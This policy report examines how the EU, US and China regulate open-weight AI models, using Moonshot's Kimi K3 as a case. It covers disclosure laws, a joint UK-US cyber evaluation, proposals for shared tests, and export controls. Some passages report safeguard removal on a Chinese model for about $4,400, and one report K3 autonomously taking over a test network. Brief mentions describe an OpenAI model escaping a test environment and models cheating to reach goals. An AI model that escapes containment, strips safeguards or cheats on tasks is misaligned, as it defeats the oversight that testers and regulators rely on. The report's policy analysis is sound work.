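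SB 53, which has applied since January 2026, mostly requires disclosure. It also covers models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and it counts publishing weights as deploying a model. Developers of these models must publish basic facts about each new one. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risks. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Fines can reach $1 million per violation.

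An open-weight developer can do all of this, because the duties concern its own documents and what it knows. The law has no shutdown rule and doesn't require developers to supervise derivatives. It may also not cover K3, because its threshold is ten times the EU's. A model trained on 30 trillion tokens would have to use about 560 billion weights per token to reach that threshold, which is 20% of K3's total. Very large models usually use a much smaller share. K3 therefore probably counts as a systemic risk under EU law but falls outside California's law.

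New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Amendments agreed when Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 made it similar to SB 53, but it gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident and allows fines of up to $3 million for repeated violations.

### What open-source developers won in California

The same problem of control arises in laws that have little to do with catastrophic risk. *Supporting Openness & Safety* (Slater, 2026) describes California's Digital Age Assurance Act of 2025, which requires operating system providers to ask users' ages and pass an age range to apps. Apple and Microsoft can do this, but a volunteer project that gives away a version of Linux may have no user accounts. The law's wording also seemed to extend responsibility to people who had only contributed code.

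After developers explained the problem, lawmakers revised the rules in 2026 through a second bill, AB 1856. The bill limits the duties to finished consumer products and exempts anyone who distributes software under terms that let recipients copy, redistribute and modify it. Colorado wrote a similar exception. Slater argues that duties should follow what each party knows and controls, not that open projects should escape regulation. He warns that small projects often lack the lawyers to make this case in time.

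These changes concern age checks, so they don't exempt AI developers from SB 53, but they are a useful model for drafting. California's AI Transparency Act, as passed in 2024, shows why careful drafting matters. It required developers to revoke, within 96 hours, the licence of anyone they knew had disabled a model's hidden labels, which a developer can't do if the licence is irrevocable.

### Federal bills after the midterms

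In September 2026, Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill on catastrophic risks from AI. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the bill would require developers of the most advanced models to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophe, and would let the government block unsafe releases. Companies could challenge a decision in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws, possibly including SB 53 and the RAISE Act. The senators had not published the bill's text, and they disagreed over who should test the models.

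The power to block a release would suit open weights better than anything the United States has now, because it would apply while the developer still has the only copy. But a mistaken refusal would be harmful, because smaller firms and researchers would lose the model entirely, while customers of a closed model might get it later with restrictions. Unless reviewers must compare a model with what is already available, they could block an American model while an equally capable Chinese one stayed on Hugging Face.

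Soares mentions another proposal, an AI kill switch that would let developers suspend their models in an emergency. It would face the same problem as SB 1047's shutdown rule. If it covered every copy, nobody could lawfully publish weights, and if it covered only copies under the developer's control, it wouldn't stop the others.

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take over in January 2027. Any bill the outgoing Congress hasn't passed by then will lapse, so its sponsors would have to reintroduce it under different committee chairs. President Trump would still have to sign any bill that passes, or Congress would have to override his veto.

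### A Chinese filing covers a service

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, apply to companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China. They exempt organisations that develop such technology but don't offer it to the Chinese public. Providers of services that could sway public opinion, which in practice include general chatbots, must undergo a security assessment and file with the authorities. The measures have no separate procedure for publishing weights.

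Moonshot AI's *Public Notice of Algorithm and Model Filing Information for Kimi* (2026) lists a November 2023 filing for the "Kimi Large Model" and a June 2024 algorithm filing. Moonshot last updated the notice on July 20, 2026, four days after it launched K3, but the notice has no separate entry for K3. The company may have told regulators more in private, but someone abroad who looks up the filing can learn only that Moonshot registered a service years earlier, not whether or how it tested K3.

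TC260-003, a Chinese technical document from 2024, sets out what a company must check before it files with the regulator. The company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, from discrimination to inciting the overthrow of the state. At least 90% of the answers in a sample must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer. A national standard on the same subject took effect in November 2025. Other regulators could usefully copy the limit on unnecessary refusals.

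These tests suit a hosted service, but they mostly measure what a model will say, which anyone with the weights can change. Under TC260-003, companies that build on another developer's base model must also use one that is already on file with the regulator. A Chinese firm therefore can't simply build a public chatbot on gpt-oss, however well the model did in OpenAI's tests.

Since September 2025, China has also required labels on AI-generated content. Services must put a hidden label in the file's data and add a visible notice where the content could mislead people. The rules forbid people from maliciously removing the labels. The EU's transparency rules also require machine-readable marks on generated content, with a deadline of December 2, 2026 for systems that were on the market before August. In both places, the company that runs a service can add the marks, but someone with a private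 copy of the model can delete the few lines of code that add them.

Version 2.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework, from September 2025, is the closest thing to an official Chinese text on open-source safety. It warns that flaws in an open model can spread to models built on it, and that criminals can use open models to make malicious ones. The framework is guidance, and China's binding duties still fall mainly on services. Those duties did not stop Moonshot from publishing K3's weights worldwide in July 2026.

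Rules for one country's services can still affect users elsewhere. If a developer trains a model to refuse political questions to pass a Chinese assessment, a newspaper in Nairobi that downloads the weights gets those refusals too. Users can remove them, as they can other refusals. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity published R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had retrained to answer questions on subjects China censors. Developers would do better to put national speech rules in filters around the model, where each host can change them, and reserve built-in safeguards for harms that nearly every country wants to prevent.

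### Where the duties meet

A developer can reuse much of its paperwork in Europe and California, because both sets of rules require a safety framework, a report on the model and notice of serious incidents. It can't reuse a Chinese filing in the same way, because China's tests cover different harms. The table shows the rules as of December 2026. Where there is no federal rule, it uses those of California and New York to represent the United States.

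| Duty | European Union | United States | China | How the duties fit together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contact with authorities before release | Notification above 10^25 FLOP | Voluntary review, closed models only | Assessment and filing for public services | Conflict: a different trigger in each place |
| Published or filed safety documents | Framework and model report for the AI Office | Public framework and report from large developers above 10^26 FLOP | Assessment filed with authorities | Coincide in the EU and California |
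| Tests | Systemic risks, including after hostile changes | Disclosure of the developer's own risk assessment | Mainly content and refusals | Overlap in part |
| Political content | No duty to refuse lawful criticism of the state | No such duty | Services must prevent banned content | Conflict if the developer builds refusals into the weights |
| Incident reports | 2 to 15 days under the Code | 15 days in California, 72 hours in New York from 2027 | Services report illegal content | Coincide in part, but a developer can't see private use |
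| Labels on generated content | Machine-readable marks | State rules for some systems | Visible and hidden labels | Coincide in the EU and China, but assume control of the running system |
| Modified models | Modifier becomes the provider above a third of the original compute | No duty under SB 53 to supervise derivatives | Operator of the service answers | Conflict: responsibility falls on different parties |
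| Correction or withdrawal | Commission can order a recall | No general power; the Senate draft would allow blocking before release | Services must stop banned output and correct the model | Assume control that an open developer loses at publication |

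## Agreeing on one test across borders

A developer that publishes one model worldwide may have to prove its safety separately in Europe, California and China, because each requires different evidence. Governments could avoid some of this repetition by sharing a test method, a test result or a decision about release.

Two institutes share a method when each runs its own tests on a model but uses the same tasks, tools, token limits and scoring. They share a result when one institute tests the model and the other relies on its findings. Sharing a decision goes much further, because one authority's approval or refusal then applies in several countries. In the EU, for example, the European Commission can order a model off the market in all 27 member countries at once. It is hard to imagine the United States and China giving each other that power, so an agreement between rivals will have to start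 with methods and results.

### How mutual recognition works

Under mutual recognition, a country accepts another country's test as if it had run the test itself. The OECD has had such a system for chemicals since 1981. A laboratory in one member country tests a new substance by agreed methods, and the other members have to accept its data, so the manufacturer doesn't have to repeat animal experiments for every market. Each government still decides whether to allow the substance. Inspectors check the laboratories regularly, and experts from other countries review the inspectors' work.

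Governments have been more cautious about computer security. About thirty of them recognise one another's certificates for products such as smart cards and firewalls, under an arrangement called the Common Criteria. In 2014 they limited automatic recognition to fairly basic evaluations, except where members had jointly written the detailed requirements for a type of product. Deeper evaluations depend more on the tester's skill, so their results are harder to compare. A worst-case test of an AI model probably has the same problem, because two honest institutes may not be equally good at attacking it.

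A regulator that wants to rely on a foreign test of an open-weight model must know that the tester examined the same files that people will download. A signed list of file fingerprints can show this. The test must also fit the regulator's decision. For example, a refusal score won't help an authority that has to judge what the model can do after retraining. An outside party should have checked that the testers are competent and independent of the developer. The result needs an expiry date, since better tools can make the same weights more dangerous a year later. The regulator's own law must also let it use foreign evidence.

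Both countries also need the same pass mark, including the number of attempts. Suppose they agree that a model may take over a test network in fewer than 10% of runs. Ten failures in a row would be too few to show that a model meets this limit. To be 95% confident, the testers need a run of *n* failures such that:

*0.9^n ≤ 0.05, so n = 29*

A country that asked for only ten runs would approve models that its partner was still testing.

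### The joint test of Kimi K3

Britain and the United States came close to a shared result in July 2026, when their institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 together. The institutes published their report on July 23, a week after Moonshot launched the model on its own service and four days before Moonshot released the weights.

The institutes used two tests. ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, contains 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs programs on web pages. "The Last Ones" is the simulated company network that AISI had also used to test GLM-5.2. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives the exact ExploitBench averages.

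| Measure | Kimi K3 | Leading US models | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32.2% | 76.2% | 24.4% |
| Full code execution, out of 41 tasks | 0 | 20 on average | 0 |
| Average step reached on the network, out of 32 | 17 | 28.5 | 11 |
| Complete attacks on the network | 1 in 10 runs | 6 and 7 in 10 runs for the best | None |

K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench without completing an attack in any of the 41 tasks. The benchmark gives credit for each stage of an attack, from crashing the program to taking control of it, and K3 earned all its points before the last stage, running any code the attacker chooses. Its true success rate on similar tasks could still be as high as about 9%, but the leading American models completed nearly half.

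The one complete attack on the network is more worrying than the average result, because it showed that K3 could take over a small, poorly defended company by itself once someone had given it a way in. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this.

The institutes had switched off the safeguards around the American models to measure their full ability. The comparison therefore shows which models are better at hacking, but not which ones an attacker can use.

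The report also places K3 on a common scale of cyber ability. The method looks at which models solved which tasks, and from this it estimates the difficulty of each task and the ability of each model together. An extra 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. If one model solves a task half the time, its odds are 1 to 1, and a model 400 points higher has odds of 10 to 1:

*10 ÷ (10 + 1) = 91%*

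Countries with different private tests could use a scale like this to compare their results, as long as they had some tasks or models in common. K3's position on the scale is less certain than the other models' positions, because the institutes had only its ExploitBench results.

The evaluation had other limits. Moonshot's hosting setup restricted the institutes to a small selection of cyber tests, and the report covers neither biology nor hostile fine-tuning. It also lists no fingerprints, so readers have to assume that the hosted model was the same as the one Moonshot published four days later. The evaluation wasn't an example of mutual recognition either, since both institutes took part and no other government had promised to accept their findings.

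### What the test could change

Neither government could have delayed the release of the weights on July 27, even if K3 had taken over the network in all ten runs. Moonshot is a Chinese company, Britain had no law requiring government approval, and the American review is voluntary and excludes open models.

A cloud company could read the report before deciding whether to host K3 and which filters to add. Security teams learned from it that a model able to attack a weak network would be available to everyone within days. Three months later, Moonshot filtered hacking material out of K3's successor. There is no sign that the report caused this, but public testing can encourage this kind of response.

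The report was more useful because it came out quickly, a week after the model's launch. In Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, a former leader of AI diplomacy at the US State Department recalls that CAISI also tested DeepSeek's R1 within a week of its release, but that the results stayed inside the Commerce Department for months while its leadership hesitated. A week was still too late to affect the release, and The Decoder quotes AISI as warning that the risk of misuse from open models is "persistent and irreversible". For the test to affect the release, Moonshot or the Chinese government would have had to agree beforehand to wait for the result.

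### Where states could agree

Several existing forums could work on a common test, but none of them can stop a release.

| Forum | Members | What it can do | Position on open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| International network of AI institutes | The United States and nine other governments | Develop and compare test methods | Works on testing, not release policy |
| World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) | 38 states by August 2026, including China and Russia | Promote cooperation | China, its host, promotes open weights |
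| UN panel and Global Dialogue | 40 experts on the panel; dialogue among states, which the US rejects | Report evidence and debate it | No agreed rule |
| Paris Call | Six countries and ten companies | Make voluntary promises | No common limit on release |
| US–China dialogue | Two governments | Exchange practices and warn of incidents | Concern about misuse by non-state groups |

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has the most technical experience, and its members already share evaluation methods. In November 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes led its first joint exercise, on Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B, partly to learn how small differences in method change a score. An open-weight model suits this work because each institute can run its own copy without the developer's permission. But China isn't a member, so the members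 can't use the network to agree with China on how to test Chinese models.

China founded the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai on July 16, 2026, the day Moonshot launched K3. CADE's *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish World AI Cooperation Organization* lists Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia among the founders. By the end of August, WAICO had 38 members, none of them Western states, according to *Developments in the internet governance environment July to August 2026* (2026) by DENIC, the registry for German internet addresses. China Daily's *Agreement signed to establish World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026) describes WAICO's aims as cooperation, global governance and the safe and fair development of AI, and mentions no power to test or block a model.

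DENIC notes that the treaty gives a role only to states. Universities and non-profit testers would therefore depend on a government to bring them in, which is a drawback for a body that might one day judge safety evidence. Kenya belongs to both WAICO and the network of institutes, so it could in principle introduce a test method used by one to the other.

Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) describes WAICO as China's attempt to counterbalance American influence over AI rules. It argues that both governments focus on who may have which models and pay too little attention to what the models do. A shared test would at least produce evidence about what the models do.

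The UN has the widest membership. Its scientific panel published a first report on July 1, 2026, and warned that by the time policymakers have the evidence, it may be too late to act on it, which is especially true of published weights. Governments discussed the report in Geneva a few days later, at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where they looked for common ground on testing, risks and standards. The US government rejects the dialogue. The panel's next report is due in April 2027, and the dialogue's next meeting is due in May.

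On November 23, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a global framework for AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). A year is a short time for diplomacy, but if open-weight models keep trailing closed ones by four to seven months in cyber ability, anyone will be able to download the equivalent of today's best closed models before the deadline.

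Smaller groups can move faster. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) describes the Paris Call, a November 9 agreement between six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Without China, home to most of the capable open-weight models, the Paris Call can't yet provide a common standard for them.

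### What Trump and Xi agreed

American and Chinese companies make most of the leading models, so a standard that left out either country would miss many of them. President Trump and President Xi met three times in 2026 before December, and AI came up each time.

Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* reports that after the two countries met in Beijing in May, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they would set up a protocol to keep AI models away from non-state actors. The Wire China mentions officially unconfirmed American press reports that the planned topics included the misuse of open-source tools by such groups. Nobody can keep published weights away from terrorists or criminals, so the protocol, taken literally, would rule out open releases of the most dangerous models. Moonshot published K3 two months after the meeting.

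At their September meeting in Washington, the leaders agreed to hold a regular dialogue about AI and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements, which are nearly identical except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence" and the Chinese State Council calls it AI. It is mildly encouraging that the two governments could agree on the text despite using different names for the technology.

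*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that nobody has said which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. For an open-weight model, a warning could only help people defend themselves. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (ABC News, 2026) reports no major breakthrough at the summit, but quotes Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, who saw the working-level contacts as an effort to make relations more durable.

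Before the third meeting, in Shenzhen in November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That would be a first step towards a shared method, though it wouldn't commit either side to adopt the other's practices.

The reported results from Shenzhen are more limited. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) describes an agreement on military uses, which a test of commercial models wouldn't cover. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports a broader agreement on safety, but a single news aggregator is weak evidence for that. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety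 Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump opposes global regulation that could constrain AI, while Xi calls for the two countries to work together on AI's risks. A narrow agreement between the two governments therefore looks more likely than American support for a UN framework.

### Secret tests

If a Chinese institute reported that a model had passed a secret test, American officials could not judge how hard the test was. Chinese officials have the same problem with the unpublished White House framework. But publishing a serious hacking test could help attackers and spoil the test for later models.

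Public tests such as ExploitBench are safer to share because the flaws are already known, but the answers may be in models' training data. Rivals could instead each contribute half of a new set of tasks, exchange digital fingerprints of their halves before testing, and run the whole set under supervision in a place both accept. Both sides would then see if the American tasks consistently favoured American models and the Chinese tasks favoured Chinese ones.

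Testing before release is harder to arrange than testing afterward, because the developer has to hand over weights that it may still decide to keep private. Few companies would send them to a rival country's government. Testers could work on the developer's machines, but the developer would then see their questions. Once the weights are public, every institute can test its own copy in private. This makes it much easier for rivals to check each other's results for open-weight models than for closed ones, but the results come too late to affect the release.

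### Mutual distrust

Just Security's article proposes standing joint assessments by the United States and its close partners. It argues that Beijing would find it harder to dismiss restrictions as American protectionism if several governments had produced the evidence. This is plausible, but the article also calls for direct action to degrade China's AI developers and expects that no Chinese model would come close to meeting its standards. A Chinese company that read it would have good reason to give the testers only what it had already published.

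There is distrust in the other direction too. The same article says that American companies document their models extensively while Chinese companies don't, and that international experts have mostly scrutinised American models. K3 was the first Chinese model to get its own assessment from UK AISI. If testers examine only the companies that cooperate, secretive companies escape bad results, and the cooperative ones may start to doubt that cooperating is worthwhile.

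The dispute over computer chips makes it harder to agree on one test. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reports that big disagreements over AI chips and export controls remained after the November meeting. A developer may fear that testing will hurt it whatever the result, because a government could use a high score to justify cutting off its chips and a low score to justify banning its model. Governments could reduce this fear by agreeing in advance on how they may use the results.

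Chatham House thinks Britain could play a special role because AISI has the technical credibility to judge what models do. But AISI tested K3 with an American partner, and China may not regard it as neutral. Singapore might be easier for both the United States and China to accept. It belongs to the network of institutes and has built its national model on Alibaba's Qwen, so it has reasons to want good relations with both countries.

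### Political content and the meaning of safety

Even if China and the United States trusted each other completely, they would disagree about what a safe model is. China's content tests cover incitement to overthrow the state, among many other risks. Just Security's article calls for American standards to measure "ideological alignment with a foreign adversary", as well as security problems such as jailbreaks and backdoors.

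If a common test included the question of whether the Chinese army killed protesters around Tiananmen Square in 1989, a model that answered accurately could fail under China's content rules, while one that denied the killings would fail under the proposed American standard. Refusing to answer would probably satisfy neither country. The same weights can't pass under both sets of rules, so a common standard has to leave the question out.

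Leaving it out has a drawback, because models that spread one government's version of history can mislead people far beyond that country. Estonia's foreign intelligence service, for example, found that DeepSeek's R1 distorted facts about the Baltic states. Even without China's agreement, national authorities can test for such distortions and publish what they find, and users can retrain an open-weight model to correct them.

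Some effects of political training are ordinary security problems, though. CrowdStrike found that R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe security flaws when a prompt mentioned subjects the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive. If it normally did so in 20% of cases, for example, that would mean up to 30%. Testers can measure this without agreeing on politics by giving the model the same programming task with and without the sensitive words and counting the flaws. The same test would work for an American model and subjects that Washington considers sensitive.

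### Proposals for common standards

The proposal in Just Security starts with countries that already trust one another, adding institutes from India, Israel, the Netherlands, Poland and Taiwan to the joint assessments. It would also have NIST write testing standards with American developers. NIST can't make its standards binding, but others can, as happened when its voluntary guidance on protecting sensitive government information, SP 800-171, became a condition in defence contracts. Cloud companies might adopt a standard for AI models first, to reassure their customers, and government buyers could follow. The article estimates that a solid testing programme at CAISI, including regular tests of Chinese models, would cost $60 million a year.

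This could work quickly, and a Chinese developer that wanted large Western cloud companies to host its model would have to take the standard seriously. It would have much less effect on private copies. Taiwan's participation would also make it very difficult for Beijing to join, although bringing Beijing in isn't the article's aim.

*Beyond the Binary* leaves more room for a wider agreement because it would have international oversight bodies, as well as national institutes, help set thresholds. The Center for Data Innovation's *Enhancing International Collaboration To Improve Open-Source AI Safety and Security* (2024) proposed common procedures for reporting AI incidents in different countries and a real say for regions that safety discussions tend to overlook. A common report form is less ambitious than a common test, but it would make the new US–China channel more useful because both governments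 would know what a warning should contain.

The UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, is studying whether lessons from arms control could apply to AI. Its project, announced in *Countering the proliferation of artificial intelligence* (2025), examines how malicious groups get AI and how well existing non-proliferation agreements might deal with this. One of its two case studies covers the malicious use of language models, including open-source ones. In *Open-source AI and its implications for international security*, Lopez Conte (2026) finds that policy has not kept pace with innovation in this area.

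Arms control usually limits things that inspectors can find and count, such as missiles or centrifuges. Nobody can count the copies of a model once its weights are published, so an agreement on open weights has to focus on the period before publication, when the developer still has the only copy.

### A minimum agreement

An agreement that both Washington and Beijing might accept would have to be short. It could contain five commitments:

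1. The agreement covers help with biological and chemical weapons and autonomous attacks on civilian computer networks. Political content and military models stay outside it.
2. A developer whose model exceeds an agreed level of ability tells its own government's testing institute 30 days before publishing the weights.
3. The institute tests the exact files, both as they are and after hostile fine-tuning with an agreed budget. It signs the results together with the files' fingerprints.
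4. Other governments receive the method, the scores and the fingerprints before publication, and can repeat the tests on the public weights afterwards.
5. Each government decides for itself whether to act on a bad result. If a release goes ahead anyway, that government warns the others through the incident channel.

Under these rules, Moonshot could still have published K3. Other countries would have had up to a month to prepare instead of four days, and the evidence would have covered both the published files and the modified versions an attacker could make from them. The gain is modest, but no government would have to let a rival decide what its companies may release.

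A government might pass its own companies' models too easily. Other institutes could expose this by testing the weights after release, and they would then be less likely to trust that government's next result, but the model would already be out. Rival governments should therefore start by recognising each other's warnings and leave approvals until later. Warnings are easier to check, because an institute that finds a dangerous ability can share its method and let another institute test whether the attack works, whereas no institute can prove that an ability is absent.

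Developers would object to the delay, especially if competitors in countries outside the agreement could publish at once. Supporters of open weights would also worry that a notice period could turn into a licensing requirement. The agreement could meet that concern by letting the release go ahead after 30 days unless a government uses a power it already has under its own law. The United States and China would still need to change their own rules, since the American review excludes open models and China's filing rules apply to services, and neither change looks easy.

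A rehearsal would be much easier because it could use models whose weights are already public. American and Chinese institutes could each test gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K3.1 Pro on the same simulated network and compare their scores. Pooling their runs would also give better evidence than either could produce alone. Four successes in 40 runs, for example, would put the true success rate between about 3% and 24%, a much narrower range than the 0.3% to 45% for K3's one success in ten. If the two institutes got very different scores from the same weights, they would have to find out why before either could rely on the other's tests.

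## Responding to foreign models that fall short

When a government tests a popular foreign open-weight model and finds it unsafe, people around the world already have the weights, and the developer answers to another government. The best response depends on who is in danger. A model that writes insecure code or is easy to hijack endangers the firms that use it, so moving them to a better model protects them. But moving honest firms to another model won't protect anyone from a model that helps people break into other people's systems, because attackers will keep using it.

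Debate over these responses has been most active in Washington and has mainly concerned Chinese models. In July 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that models from China should meet the same standards as American ones. But Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) pointed out that the United States did not yet have detailed safety standards for its own models, so it was unclear what standards a Chinese model would have to meet.

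### Export controls before and after publication

An export control forbids a company from sending something abroad without a licence. It can work for model weights as long as the developer has the only copy. WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025) describes a US rule from January 2025 that covered the weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning. The rule excluded published models, so a company might have needed a licence to send its weights to one foreign customer, but the rule no longer applied once the company had published them.

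The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025. That August, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, said he opposed export controls on open-weight models, according to Export Compliance Daily's *White House Official* (2025).

Even a strict American rule wouldn't cover a Chinese company's own weights. When Moonshot uploaded Kimi K3, it wasn't exporting anything from the United States, and only the Chinese government could have stopped it. China might use that power one day. President Xi called for open source in a July 2026 speech. Webster (2026) points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Xi also asked for "security and controllability", and concludes that China has not yet decided how to balance the two.

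### What the June directive showed

The June 2026 order against Anthropic was the first time the United States had applied export controls to an AI model instead of the chips that train it, as Lawfare notes. Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 immediately, but the order's legal basis was shaky.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company that it now needs a licence. The letter cited a provision on military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia, but the department applied it to all foreign nationals. Cody's *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) adds that these included Anthropic's own foreign employees.

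Under US rules, giving a foreigner inside the country access to controlled technology counts as an export only if the company "releases" the technology. Someone who receives a model's weights has probably received the technology. A Fable user received only answers, and the department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these controls. The government could reply that users can copy some of a model's ability through distillation, or training another model on its answers. The Harvard Law Review essay finds this argument far-fetched. People can also work backwards from a finished program to its source code, yet the rules don't treat giving a foreigner the program as a release.

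Handing over a model's weights probably counts as a release, so the government has a better legal claim to control it than to control access to a hosted model. But once the weights are public, the exception for published technology is likely to apply, and the government can't stop people using the model by shutting down a server.

The government lifted the order after Anthropic agreed to additional safeguards, so the pressure may have made two models safer, but customers lost access for 18 days. Cody thinks the reversal shows that such a restriction is hard to sustain while other companies offer similar capabilities.

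### Chips, sanctions and the next model

Once a model's weights are published, export controls depend on the other chokepoints that Khawam mentions. For a Chinese open-weight model, one candidate is the supply of chips, since the developer needs thousands of them to train its next model. Another is access to American hosted models, which Chinese developers have allegedly distilled on a large scale.

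Developers can get around both chokepoints. Kratsios accused Moonshot of using export-controlled Nvidia servers in Thailand and a platform designed to hide its distillation, according to Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026). Within hours, Bessent threatened sanctions and "Entity List designations". American firms often need a licence to supply technology to a company on the Entity List, but the list doesn't restrict what Americans download from that company.

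Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, is already on that list, but it still trained GLM-5.3 and published the weights. NIST called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model at the time. The listing may have slowed the company, but it didn't stop the release or add any safeguards.

Limits on chips can still help defenders by delaying the next model, which gives them more time to repair their systems. American chip makers bear part of the cost in lost sales. Schiffer (2026), in *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory*, argues that export controls can no longer determine who leads in AI. But controls that fail to preserve America's lead could still improve safety by giving hospitals a few more months to install updates.

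### What the House committees found

On November 20, 2026, two House committees, chaired by Republicans John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, published the results of a seven-month investigation into American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models (House Select Committee on China, *Joint Investigation Report* announcement, 2026). The committees examined three companies.

| Company | What it uses | What investigators learned |
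|---|---|---|
| Airbnb | Customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen | An assistant handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another model summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls |
| DoorDash | 25 Chinese model families, each costing at least $5,000 to run | Replacing one model could take up to six months, but most uses could switch almost immediately |
| Anysphere, maker of the Cursor coding tool | A Moonshot model, as the base of its own Composer 2 | The origin became public only after an independent developer identified it |

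IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb and DoorDash had not paid any Chinese developer. The lawmakers' committees accept that running a model on American servers substantially reduces the risk of sending user data to China. This also makes the model's use harder to track, because there are no payments to the developer to count.

The committees' position is that China deliberately uses cheap open-weight models to make other countries dependent on it. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) sets out their main evidence:

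- **Use.** Chinese models made up 41% of downloads from the leading site over the preceding year.
- **Competition.** The best American open-weight model came tenth in a recent ranking, behind six Chinese ones.
- **Copying.** US agencies assessed in September that six Chinese developers had distilled American models on an industrial scale, probably with their government's knowledge.
- **Safeguards.** For an estimated $4,400, testers cut the refusal rate of Zhipu's newest model from about 95% to between 3% and 6%.

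Downloads are a rough measure of use, since one company may download a model repeatedly and another may serve millions of people from one copy. The alarming $4,400 figure mostly shows a weakness of open weights in general. OpenAI reduced refusals in its own gpt-oss to nearly zero with further training, so an American replacement for Zhipu's model could have the same problem.

In their foreword, published by the House Homeland Security Committee, the chairmen compare these models to network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. Small American carriers bought that equipment because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to remove it. The chairmen argue that AI could be worse, because a company can adapt and rename a model and build it into other products, whereas a radio stays on its tower. They are right that models are harder to trace, but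 models may also be much easier to replace, as DoorDash's answers suggest, because a firm can often switch models without physically replacing equipment.

The committees made 12 recommendations. According to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), these include an American open-weight programme, a standard for recording where models come from, systematic testing of Chinese models, and a ban on using those models in federal contract work and sensitive parts of critical infrastructure. The committees also want agencies to share more information about threats and to penalise illicit distillation.

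China had already rejected the thinking behind such measures. *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026) reports that China's embassy in Washington responded to a separate disclosure plan two days before the committees published their findings. The embassy said that politicising technology would "only stifle global AI advances" and promised to protect Chinese companies' lawful rights. In July, Xi had warned countries not to stretch the idea of national security to put their own interests above others'. These replies don't address the evidence of weak safeguards, which Chinese developers could answer by publishing better tests.

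### A national ban

A ban would restrict companies that obey a country's laws, including cloud hosts, download sites and firms that build products, but it couldn't reach private copies or attackers abroad. It would hurt start-ups and researchers most. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, told Axios that losing access to all Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research".

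In July 2026, when the US administration was reportedly considering a ban, Chatham House argued against it on the grounds that bans restrict who may have AI without changing what the models do. Its main example was the OpenAI model that broke out of a test and into Hugging Face. That model was American and ran on American chips in an American data centre. Chatham House also cited AISI research in which every model tested sometimes cheated to reach a goal.

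Chatham House advised Britain not to copy an American ban, because British firms that can't afford the largest American laboratories' fees would suffer most. It cited an estimate from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz that about 80% of start-ups using open models depend on Chinese ones. Andreessen Horowitz later signed the industry letter in favour of open weights, so it is hardly neutral, but it does learn about the market from the companies it funds.

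The argument against a ban is strongest when the ban is meant to stop hacking, and weaker when the model endangers its own users. CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek's R1 writes less secure code when a prompt mentions politically sensitive subjects. A power company has a good reason to avoid a model like that, but it could do so without a national ban.

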